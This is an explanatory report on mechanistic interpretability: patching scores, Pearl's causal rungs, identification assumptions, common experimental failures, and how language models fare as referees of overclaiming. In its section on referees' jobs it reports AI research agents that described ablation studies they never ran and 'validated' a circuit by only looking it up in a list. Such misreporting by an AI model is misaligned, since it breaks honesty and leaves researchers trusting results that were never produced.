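# Can Language Models Referee the Causal Validity of Interpretability Claims?

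## What makes an interpretability claim causal, and what would it take to check one?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining and altering the numbers inside it. They usually report their results as interpretability claims, which are statements about what an internal part of the network does or represents, such as "this component copies names" or "this direction represents refusal." Most of these claims are causal, even when they don't use the word "cause", because saying that a part does something implies that the output would differ if the part were different. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers committed themselves to causal claims, mostly without saying so, when they set out to reverse-engineer networks.

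A model referee is a language model asked to judge whether a piece of research is sound, either from the text alone or with the code and data as well. What it would have to judge to check a causal claim depends on how the experiments work.

### The parts and the tools

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. When a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", the activations at "Tower" might, after a few layers, encode that the tower is in Paris. These numbers have no labels, so most interpretability work consists of finding out what information they carry.

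Attention heads are the components that move information between token positions. For example, a language model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, certain heads, called "name movers", attend from the last word back to an earlier name and copy it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name across 500 such prompts.

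A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small includes both the name movers and heads that detect the repeat of "John". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) imagine a simpler circuit with two components that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the score of "Prize".

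A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. For example, they might collect the layer-12 activations for texts with known sentiment and fit a logistic regression to them. If it correctly classifies 92% of new texts as positive or negative, sentiment is recoverable from layer 12.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features out of a very large stock:

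$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $b$ a constant offset, $d_f$ the fixed direction for feature $f$, and $z_f$ the strength of that feature on this token, which is zero for nearly all features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses public dictionaries of 131,072 features per layer for Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, and one of its tasks is to find the feature that responds to Portuguese. Researchers can also add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering. If the replies turn Portuguese, the feature has some influence on the output.

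Component ablation removes part of a model to see what stops working. An experimenter replaces an attention head's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks whether the model still completes the sentence with "Mary". This is different from an ablation study, common throughout machine learning, in which researchers rerun a method without one ingredient to see whether that ingredient matters. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator for interpretability research and ran an ablation study on it. One restricted version could see only the final report, and another had access to the code but could not run it. The study did not intervene on any model's internal components. Because the term has both meanings, a referee who asks for "an ablation" should specify which kind.

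Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another run of the same network, which makes it more selective than ablation. Zeroing a component while the model processes "The Colosseum is in" disturbs everything the component carries, which may include the language of the sentence, the landmark, and that the question is about a location. Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" instead changes only the landmark, and copying from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language.

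### What a patching score shows

The standard procedure takes three runs. In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, the experimenter repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the clean run. If the model answers "Paris", that component affects the answer.

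To put a number on this, researchers compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalise it:

$$\text{patching score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. The patch raised it by 3 − (−1) = 4, and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 4 − (−1) = 5, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. A score of 0 would mean the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean run's value.

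Scores can fall outside that range. A negative score means that the patch pushed the model further towards "Rome". On a prompt that the model already gets wrong, the denominator (clean minus corrupted) can be negative, and then a higher score means a worse answer. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) takes the absolute value of the denominator to avoid this. So two papers that both report a normalised logit difference may not have computed the same thing.

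A score of 0.8 means that, on this pair of prompts, restoring this one activation was enough to recover four fifths of the preference for "Paris" over "Rome". That is a fairly strong causal result, but it does not mean that the component accounts for 80% of the behaviour. Scores for different components need not add up to 1, because a late component has already taken in the results of earlier ones. In the Nobel example, with random words as the corrupted prompt, patching the neuron alone restores "Prize" completely, while patching the head alone restores nothing, even though the circuit cannot work without the head. To find the head, the experimenter has to patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching clean activations into a corrupted run as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and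 the reverse as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. A component can pass either test without passing the other.

The 0.8 also doesn't show how the difference rose. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" a logit of 9 and "Rome" 10, and the patched run gives them 9 and 6. The difference rises from −1 to 3 only because "Rome" falls. A patch that merely damaged the model could do that, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual answers too. They still trust the logit difference more than other metrics because it ignores components that raise both answers equally and is less erratic than probability, where an increase of 2 logits can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point.

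Finally, the score reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" picks out components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss any component that encodes only that the answer should be a country, since that holds for both prompts.

### Three rungs of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this for interpretability with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

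Researchers working on the rung of association record a layer's activations over many prompts, note whether the model refused, and test whether the activations predict refusal, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, where $y$ is refusal and $h$ is the activations. A positive result justifies saying that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal", because the rest of the network might not use the information.

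To intervene, the experimenter sets the activations to a chosen value, written $do(h := \tilde{h})$, and compares how often the model refuses with and without the change. If the rate changes, intervening at this layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. The experimenter cannot yet conclude that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes to refusal may exist, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse).

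A counterfactual question is about one event that has already happened. For example, after a particular jailbreak succeeds, we can ask what change in the activations would have led the model to refuse that time. An answer supports a claim about that one run, and extending the claim to other prompts requires further argument.

To compute a counterfactual by Pearl's method, one first infers from the observed run what background conditions must have held, then changes the activation, then computes the outcome under those same conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, and that most "counterfactual" claims in the field are interventional results described in counterfactual language. For a single run of a network with its randomness switched off, the two seem to coincide, because there are no hidden background conditions to infer and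 rerunning the jailbroken prompt with one activation changed gives the counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues themselves list when the two coincide as an open question. Even where they do, the result does not yet explain the jailbreak, because a strong enough push towards refusal would probably make a model refuse almost anything, whatever the jailbreak had altered.

### What the evidence has to assume

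An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question if we could compute it. For a probe, the estimand is how well a concept can be decoded from a given layer. For a patching experiment, it might be the average change in logit difference, over a specified set of prompts, when a specified activation is set to a specified value. To answer "Is this the honesty feature?", someone must first choose an estimand, because the question doesn't define one.

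Even with the right estimand, the evidence may not be enough to determine its value. Suppose we want to know how much a layer's activations affect refusal, but we know only that they predict it. An earlier layer might detect violent words in the prompt, and its signal could cause both the activations and the refusal. That signal would be a confound, something that varies with the factor being tested and could explain the result instead. The data would fit both explanations equally well. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause.

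Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, set out such assumptions method by method. A circuit claim based on patching assumes that the patched components cover all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate parallel circuits that are normally inactive, and that the metric reflects the behaviour being studied. Causal claims about sparse autoencoder features assume that the dictionary has recovered the model's own features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them, that these features do not split into simpler ones, that each represents one concept, and that no causally relevant features are missing. Researchers who ablate what a probe found assume that the ablation removes the whole concept. Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification". A patching score of 0.8 is validation because it measures what changed, but attributing that change to one mechanism rather than another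 depends on the assumptions.

Authors seldom state these assumptions in one place. Lin and Liu searched the main texts of ten hand-picked interpretability papers and found partial discussion in six and a dedicated section in none. They also report no dedicated section in a set of thirty papers, but the two human coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has one. The ten-paper result is better evidence, though the sample is small and had a single coder. If it is typical, a referee will often have to reconstruct the assumptions before judging them.

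### What a referee has to do

Suppose researchers report the 0.8 from above for one layer and conclude that the layer stores the locations of landmarks. A competent referee of their paper has four jobs.

1. Match the claim to the evidence. "Stores" goes well beyond "was sufficient on the prompts we tried". Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist for this: write down the estimand, the rung of the method and the rung of the claim, and revise if the claim sits higher. It is less mechanical than it sounds, since they place "X encodes Y" under association in the checklist and on the third rung in the codebook for their own annotation study.
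2. Look for rival explanations. The layer might carry "French" rather than "in Paris". Another layer might score just as well. The patch might have suppressed "Rome" without doing anything for "Paris".
3. Notice what is missing. Here that would include a patch in the reverse direction, other landmarks and other phrasings. This is an awkward job because nothing on the page points to the gap.
4. Check that the authors ran the experiment they describe. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the evaluator that he built with Bai and others, describes AI agents that reported ablation studies with no trace of them in the code. Another agent's "validation" of a circuit only looked up whether a component was on the list of components it had started from.

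A referee can attempt the first three jobs from the text. The fourth requires the code and data. So does checking whether someone else can reproduce the results and whether the findings carry over to new models and inputs, which Bai and colleagues think a reviewer also wants to know.

Interpretability research suits AI agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and agents now produce many such studies. By late 2025, Tan thought the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 936 agents, about two thirds of them running on Claude models, wrote 936 studies. Most of the experiments trained or probed open-weight language models. Bai and colleagues' human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check one interpretability study and its code.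 At that rate, checking all 936 studies would take one person about a working year. This workload is the reason to consider using a model referee as a gate, a step that research must pass before anyone accepts, publishes or relies on it.

Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that blinded raters scored the agents' studies above recent human preprints on rigour and on measured claims, but below them on novelty and significance. The three rungs help to show where agents do fall short. Tan, He and colleagues gave ten agents 20 concepts each and asked them to find the sparse autoencoder feature that matched each concept. The best agent on association, measured by how selectively the chosen feature responds to the concept, was Kimi K3, which scored 92.9 against 98.9 for features that experts had picked. The best on intervention, measured by how far the feature steers the model's output, was Grok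 4.6, which scored 31.5 against 57.8. Some of the steering gap may come from the baseline, since several expert features were already public steering presets. But the agents also often misread their own measurements, and a fluent write-up can pass a misreading on to the referee. It is also unsafe to judge an agent's explanation by whether it resembles one that people have already written. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a study of an agent that analyses circuits component by component, found that such apparent agreement can mask deeper problems with the evaluation.

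## How can an interpretability experiment fail to support its causal claim?

Many interpretability experiments that fail to support their causal claims still report correct measurements. In a patching experiment, for example, the patch may have changed the logit difference as reported, and another lab could reproduce the result. To catch such failures, a referee has to know how each kind arises and which check would expose it.

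### Patching one component at a time

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the network's answer depends on the larger of the two outputs, the heads are redundant, since either is enough. If it depends on the smaller, both are necessary.

| Experiment | A | B | Redundant heads (larger output) | Jointly needed heads (smaller output) |
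|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A from the clean run | 0 | 1 | 1 (no change) | 0 (behaviour lost) |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 1 (behaviour restored) | 0 (no change) |

If heads A and B are redundant, restoring A brings back the whole behaviour, but removing A changes nothing. Researchers who only restore A may wrongly conclude that the network depends on it, and those who only remove A would wrongly report that it plays no part. If the behaviour needs both heads, removing A destroys it, but restoring A alone brings none of it back. Researchers who only remove A may then wrongly conclude that A produces the answer by itself. Patching in both directions can reveal these mistakes, as can patching A and B together, since removing both redundant heads does break the behaviour.

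Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. When an experimenter ablates a name mover in GPT-2 small, backup heads start to copy the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups restore about 70% of a lost effect, so a head that normally adds 2 logits would appear to add only 0.6. Other heads make the right answer less likely. A proposed circuit that omits all of these opposing heads can match the full model's performance with only half of the helpful heads, so it can look complete when it isn't.

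*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines a general problem with circuit papers. They measure one head's effect and then reuse that number when describing the rest of the mechanism, which assumes that the effect stays the same when another head changes. Suppose head A feeds a later head B, and let $a$ and $b$ be the distances of their outputs from their clean values. Suppose also that $b = a$ whenever B computes its output normally. One hypothesis is that the logit difference changes by $b$, and another is that it changes by $b + a(b - a)$. If we patch A so that $a = 2$, then $b$ also becomes 2, and both hypotheses predict 2. If we patch B so that $b = 3$, then $a$ stays at 0, and both predict 3. The extra term is zero whenever $a = 0$ or $b = a$, and patching either head alone always produces one of these cases. To separate the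 hypotheses, we have to patch both heads together. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, for example, they predict 3 and 5.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single-head patching leaves undetermined. If the logit difference can be any polynomial of degree 3 or less in two heads' outputs, it has 10 free coefficients. When the connection between the heads is linear, as here, single-head patching fixes only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five heads, it fixes 16 of 56, leaving 71% undetermined. By contrast, single-head patching misses only terms of degree 5 or more through an idealised normalisation step, and none through an idealised softmax.

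In trained networks, the recorded outputs scatter around such lines, which makes single-head patching more informative. Across 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single-head patching always gave some evidence about every polynomial in the class, but that evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when the experimenters patched both heads at once than when they patched only one.

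To measure the interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues use four runs:

$$T = Y_{\text{both changed}} - Y_{\text{A changed, B held}} - Y_{\text{B changed}} + Y_{\text{clean}}$$

If the heads' effects simply add, $T$ is 0. For the redundant heads in the table, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and for the jointly needed heads, it is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. On the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, $T$ was typically only 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, though its largest value in the median run was 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small values. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory, because most of the values for their control heads were too close to numerical noise for a comparison. They also fixed the name mover's output by hand, so they did not test whether the earlier head changes that output.

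The usual assumption was roughly right for this pair of heads, but single-head data could not have shown that. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to such data and used it to predict $T$. The model's typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always guessing zero.

### Effects through a dormant path

Researchers often want to patch less than a whole component, because a network may store a concept as a direction across many neurons. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, they copy over only the part of the activations that lies along it:

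$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector in the run under study and $h'$ is the one from the other run. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding such directions. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, then uses gradient descent to search for a direction whose patching changes the network's answers as that model predicts. This approach is called causal abstraction, and it is usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the predicted answer.

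*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a successful patch of this kind can mislead. Its example is a tiny network with one input $x$, three hidden units holding $(x, 0, x)$, and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The network copies its input to its output through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

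Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0) scaled to length 1, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This is a full effect, the same as patching the third unit, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and moved it into the second unit, which never varies in normal use. The effect therefore comes from a path that the patch created, and doesn't show that the network stores $x$ along this direction.

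Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 small, where distributed alignment search picked out a direction in the layer-8 feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately) that seemed to carry which of the two names came first. Patching along it cut the logit difference by 46.7%. They then split the direction into a part that the block's output weights cancel and a part that reaches the rest of the network. Patching only the second part cut the logit difference by 13.5%. Patching the whole block didn't cut it at all, which is also a warning sign. A direction in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) lost much less of its effect under the same check, going from 140.7% to 127.5%.

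Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see such cases as ordinary facts about distributed representations. For example, the tiny network can also be read as computing $x - x + x$, with two copies of the input that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the two descriptions are equivalent, but thought it implausible that nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components contains such a pair.

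Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects genuine directions. In the tiny network, they split the third unit's own direction in the same way, and only 20% of its effect survives. But they don't rescale the surviving part to length 1, as the patching formula requires. Rescaling it restores the full effect, although they state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. After rescaling, the misleading direction passes too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that reaches it. So the example is weak evidence of how the check performs in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions.

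Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch that reduced the logit difference by 46.7% changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component with an effect that large is important even if it rarely flips the answer. Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on factual recall, in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction fitted that way may only return the other fact's answer.

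### Choices that change the result

The corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment can find. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the right answer is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, but it also moves the right answer from second position to first. A head that responds to this change could be tracking the name or its position. If the experimenter also swaps the first two names, the right answer is still "John" but comes second again, so only the name differs from the original prompt.

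Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the network's representation of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing those words. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but that layer hardly stood out with word swaps. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On name completion in GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different attention heads, and noise made one helpful head look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states it doesn't enter in normal use. They don't claim that noise always exaggerates the peak, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, word swaps produced the sharper one.

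An experiment can also miss components because of its metric. Zhang and Nanda found that experiments measuring probability can miss heads that hurt performance. If corruption has already brought the probability of the right answer close to zero, such a head can't lower it much further. Measuring accuracy misses any contribution too small to change the top answer.

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and report faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a score:

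- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them
- what value to put in
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else

One study compared seven earlier papers and found that each used a different combination of ablation settings, such as what is ablated and what value replaces it. Seemingly minor changes to these settings can change the score considerably. For example, the name-completion circuit is a set of connections between heads, but its discoverers tested it by ablating whole heads. That leaves every connection among the remaining heads intact, including those the circuit doesn't contain. Replacing an activation with its average over a dataset removes only what varies across that dataset, so the choice of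 dataset helps define the task the circuit has to perform. A referee can ask the authors to repeat the test under other reasonable settings and to limit the claim to the settings where it holds.

### Missing baselines

A score means little until we know what a network that has learned nothing would get. The automatic scores for sparse autoencoder features are an example. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then reads new passages with some words marked and judges from the description whether the marks show where the feature is active. If it judges accurately, the feature counts as interpretable.

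Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies of them with randomised weights. The trained and random versions of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, got similar automated interpretability scores. A control that fed the model fresh noise for every token scored near chance, so the metric does measure something, but it may be something simple. For example, even an untrained network can have a feature that is active on the word "the", and such a feature is easy to describe correctly.

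The smallest models showed a clearer gap between trained and random networks, so the result doesn't hold at every size. Heap and colleagues also found a measure that did separate the two. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained networks than in random ones, where they stayed tied to one token or a few.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features makes precise changes to the output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. However, one of the baselines still had plenty of room to learn, because it let each feature's direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random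 starting point in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

Their test on artificial data is easier to interpret because they built the activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance in these activations, but one recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

Causal abstraction also needs a baseline. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allowed the search to use nonlinear mappings between the network and the simple causal model, instead of linear ones. With a flexible enough mapping, the match was close to perfect even in networks that could not do the task. An author who reports a near-perfect match should therefore also report the match for an untrained network.

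### Approximate patching

Patching every component of a large model separately is expensive, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. If $M(a)$ is the output score as a function of one activation, and the patch would change that activation by $\delta$, the true effect and the estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

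The estimate treats $M$ as a straight line. Suppose $M(a) = a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

Zhang and Wang measured such errors on 14 combinations of model and task in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026). For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, which researchers cannot predict from the patched component alone. In GPT-2 small, one head in the name-completion circuit ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect. A researcher who ran the real patch only on the 20 components with the highest estimates would not have tested this head.

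Zhang and Wang propose a warning score, which is the size of the first term the estimate omits divided by the estimate. In the example above it is 4/4 = 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the misranked head it was 1.32. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Adding the omitted term usually reduces the error, but for name completion on Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and only a correction in several smaller steps brought it back down. The safest check is still to run real patches, including on some components just below the cut-off.

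### Reading "encodes" into a probe

Authors often write that a layer "encodes" a concept when they have shown only that a probe can decode it. The network may not use the information that the probe decodes. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, a probe on the first hidden unit would recover the input perfectly, although changing that unit cannot affect the output. The second unit always holds 0, so a probe would find nothing there, but changing it affects the output more than changing any other unit.

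Automatic descriptions of features have the same weakness. As Joshi and colleagues note, a description that predicts when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does. Ablating the direction the probe found is a better test, but it may remove other information along with the concept. If behaviour doesn't change, the network may still be using a second copy of the concept stored elsewhere.

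### What a high score leaves untested

Each of these failures violates an identification assumption. For each method, the table shows both the assumptions that Lin and Liu list and the score that authors usually report.

| Method | What the causal claim assumes | Usual score | Why a high score doesn't establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The components cover every causal path, the patch opens no dormant one, and the metric captures the behaviour | Patching effect | The effect may travel along a dormant or parallel path |
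| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own, each is indivisible and stands for one concept, and none that matter are missing | Change in behaviour when steering | Steering shows that a feature has an effect, but other sets of features might do as well |
| Causal abstraction | The match with the simple causal model holds under intervention, and the search found a real match | Interchange intervention accuracy | The search may have produced the match |
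| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a small part of the network, the ablation removes all of it, and the measured behaviour reflects it | Change in behaviour after ablation | If nothing changes, the concept may be spread out |

A faithfulness score compares outputs, but most of these assumptions are about how the network produced those outputs. In the tiny network, patching along the genuine direction and patching along the misleading one both give an output of 3, so both get the full score. With the redundant heads, a circuit that contains only A is 100% faithful, even though B does the same work. The score also can't test whether the metric suits the behaviour, because it is computed from that metric. Similarly, if a random autoencoder dictionary preserves the model's performance, a high score can't show that a trained one found the model's own features.

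To test an assumption, one has to look for a case where it would fail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested the assumption that sparse autoencoders find a model's one true set of features by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, two such autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only about 30% of them, so it is unlikely that both found the true set. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, a weaker claim that the evidence supports.

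Causal abstraction usually also assumes that the variables of the simple model occupy separate parts of the network's activations. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), interchange intervention accuracy relies on this assumption, but real networks may well store several variables in the same place.

### What a referee would need to see

Some of these errors are visible in the text. A referee can see that the authors restored a head but never removed it, that their corrupted prompt changed two things at once, or that they call a layer "the sentiment representation" because a probe worked there. A referee can also check whether they relied on attribution patching alone and whether they report a random or untrained baseline, but has to think to look for the baseline.

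Other errors show up only in the code. Authors may write "we ablated the head" without saying what value they substituted for its output or at which token positions. The code also shows how they normalised the score, whether they chose a direction on the same prompts they tested it on, and whether they ran the experiment at all. Wu and colleagues, for example, refer readers to Makelov and colleagues' code for the details of the factual recall experiment.

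The remaining questions need new experiments, because nobody can tell from the text and code alone whether a backup head would take over, whether a direction works through a dormant path, whether two heads' effects add, or how far off a gradient estimate is. A referee who has only the paper can often say that a claim is unsupported, but rarely that it is false. Some of these experiments need little extra compute. The dormant-path check takes one more patch, and the four-run test takes two more runs for each pair of values tested. A random baseline for a sparse autoencoder needs more. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each autoencoder.

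## Can models tell when a claim goes beyond its method?

To catch overclaiming, a referee mostly needs the paper itself, because it contains both what the authors did and how they describe it. Joshi and colleagues tried language models on this task in a pilot study of interpretability papers. Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, extracted 186 claims, and gave each claim two numbers from 1 to 3, matching Pearl's rungs of association, intervention and counterfactual. The method rung is the highest level that the method can establish, and the claim rung is the level that the wording implies. The score is the difference:

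$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung})$$

Any gap above 0 marks a claim whose wording may go beyond its evidence.

### One claim through the codebook

Take the layer-12 sentiment probe described earlier, and suppose the researchers who trained it write "the model encodes sentiment in layer 12". The codebook (the written rules that Claude followed) puts probing on rung 1, since nobody intervened on the network. It puts "encodes" on rung 3, along with "represents", "computes" and "the circuit". The gap is 3 − 1 = 2, the largest possible. The researchers could shrink it by doing another experiment or by claiming less:

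| Evidence | Wording | Method rung | Claim rung | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | "The model encodes sentiment in layer 12" | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe | "The model may encode sentiment in layer 12" | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe | "Sentiment is decodable from layer 12" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablating the probe's direction changes the output | "The model encodes sentiment in layer 12" | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ablating the probe's direction changes the output | "Ablating this direction degrades performance" | 2 | 2 | 0 |

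As the second row shows, hedging doesn't lower the claim rung. The annotator only records less confidence in the score.

The codebook also grades methods by type, so a badly designed patching experiment still gets rung 2. In the tiny network, for example, patching along a misleading direction sends the effect through a dormant unit. A paper claiming that "this direction mediates the answer" would still have a gap of 0, because the codebook counts "mediates" as rung-2 language. A gap of 0 therefore means only that the wording suits the type of method, and most of the experimental failures described earlier would pass.

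### How many claims the models flagged

Claude did the main annotation interactively, with some human oversight. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of 1 and 23 had a gap of 2, so 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). Typically, authors had used activation patching and then described the result with words like "performs" or "the circuit". Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

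Joshi and colleagues then gave the same 186 claims to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, this time with one fixed prompt per claim. Each model got the paper's text, the codebook and the same worked examples.

| Model | Claims flagged | Share | Mean method rung | Mean claim rung | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 64 | 34.4% | 1.75 | 2.17 | 4.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 41.9% | 1.69 | 2.22 | 4.28 |
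| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83 | 44.6% | 1.67 | 2.22 | 4.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94 | 50.5% | 1.62 | 2.12 | 4.19 |
| Qwen 3 | 109 | 58.6% | 1.73 | 2.40 | 4.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 118 | 63.4% | 1.78 | 2.54 | 4.99 |
| Mistral Large | 122 | 65.6% | 1.77 | 2.56 | 4.55 |

Mistral Large flagged nearly twice as many claims as DeepSeek V3. The models agreed more often about what the researchers had done than about what their words meant. All seven gave the same method rung to 69.9% of the claims, but the same claim rung to only 34.4%. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.66 for the method rung and 0.56 for the claim rung. Only the method rung met the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance for substantial agreement.

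The models' confidence scores did not help in choosing between them. Alpha for these scores was 0.11, so the models barely agreed on which claims were hard. The three models that flagged the most claims were also the most confident.

I put less weight on the 53.5% than its confidence interval suggests. The interval accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of annotator, and the same Claude model produced 41.9%, below the interval, when it worked from a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues expected a difference because the interactive session involved repeated refinement. But an author whose paper had to pass such a check would want to know which procedure the referee used.

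In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. In two cases, Claude had misread the method and missed that the researchers had intervened on the network. Such mistakes put the method on too low a rung, which can make a claim seem to go beyond its method when it doesn't. They seem fairly rare, though, and the disagreement over wording is a much bigger source of uncertainty.

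### Why agreement isn't validity

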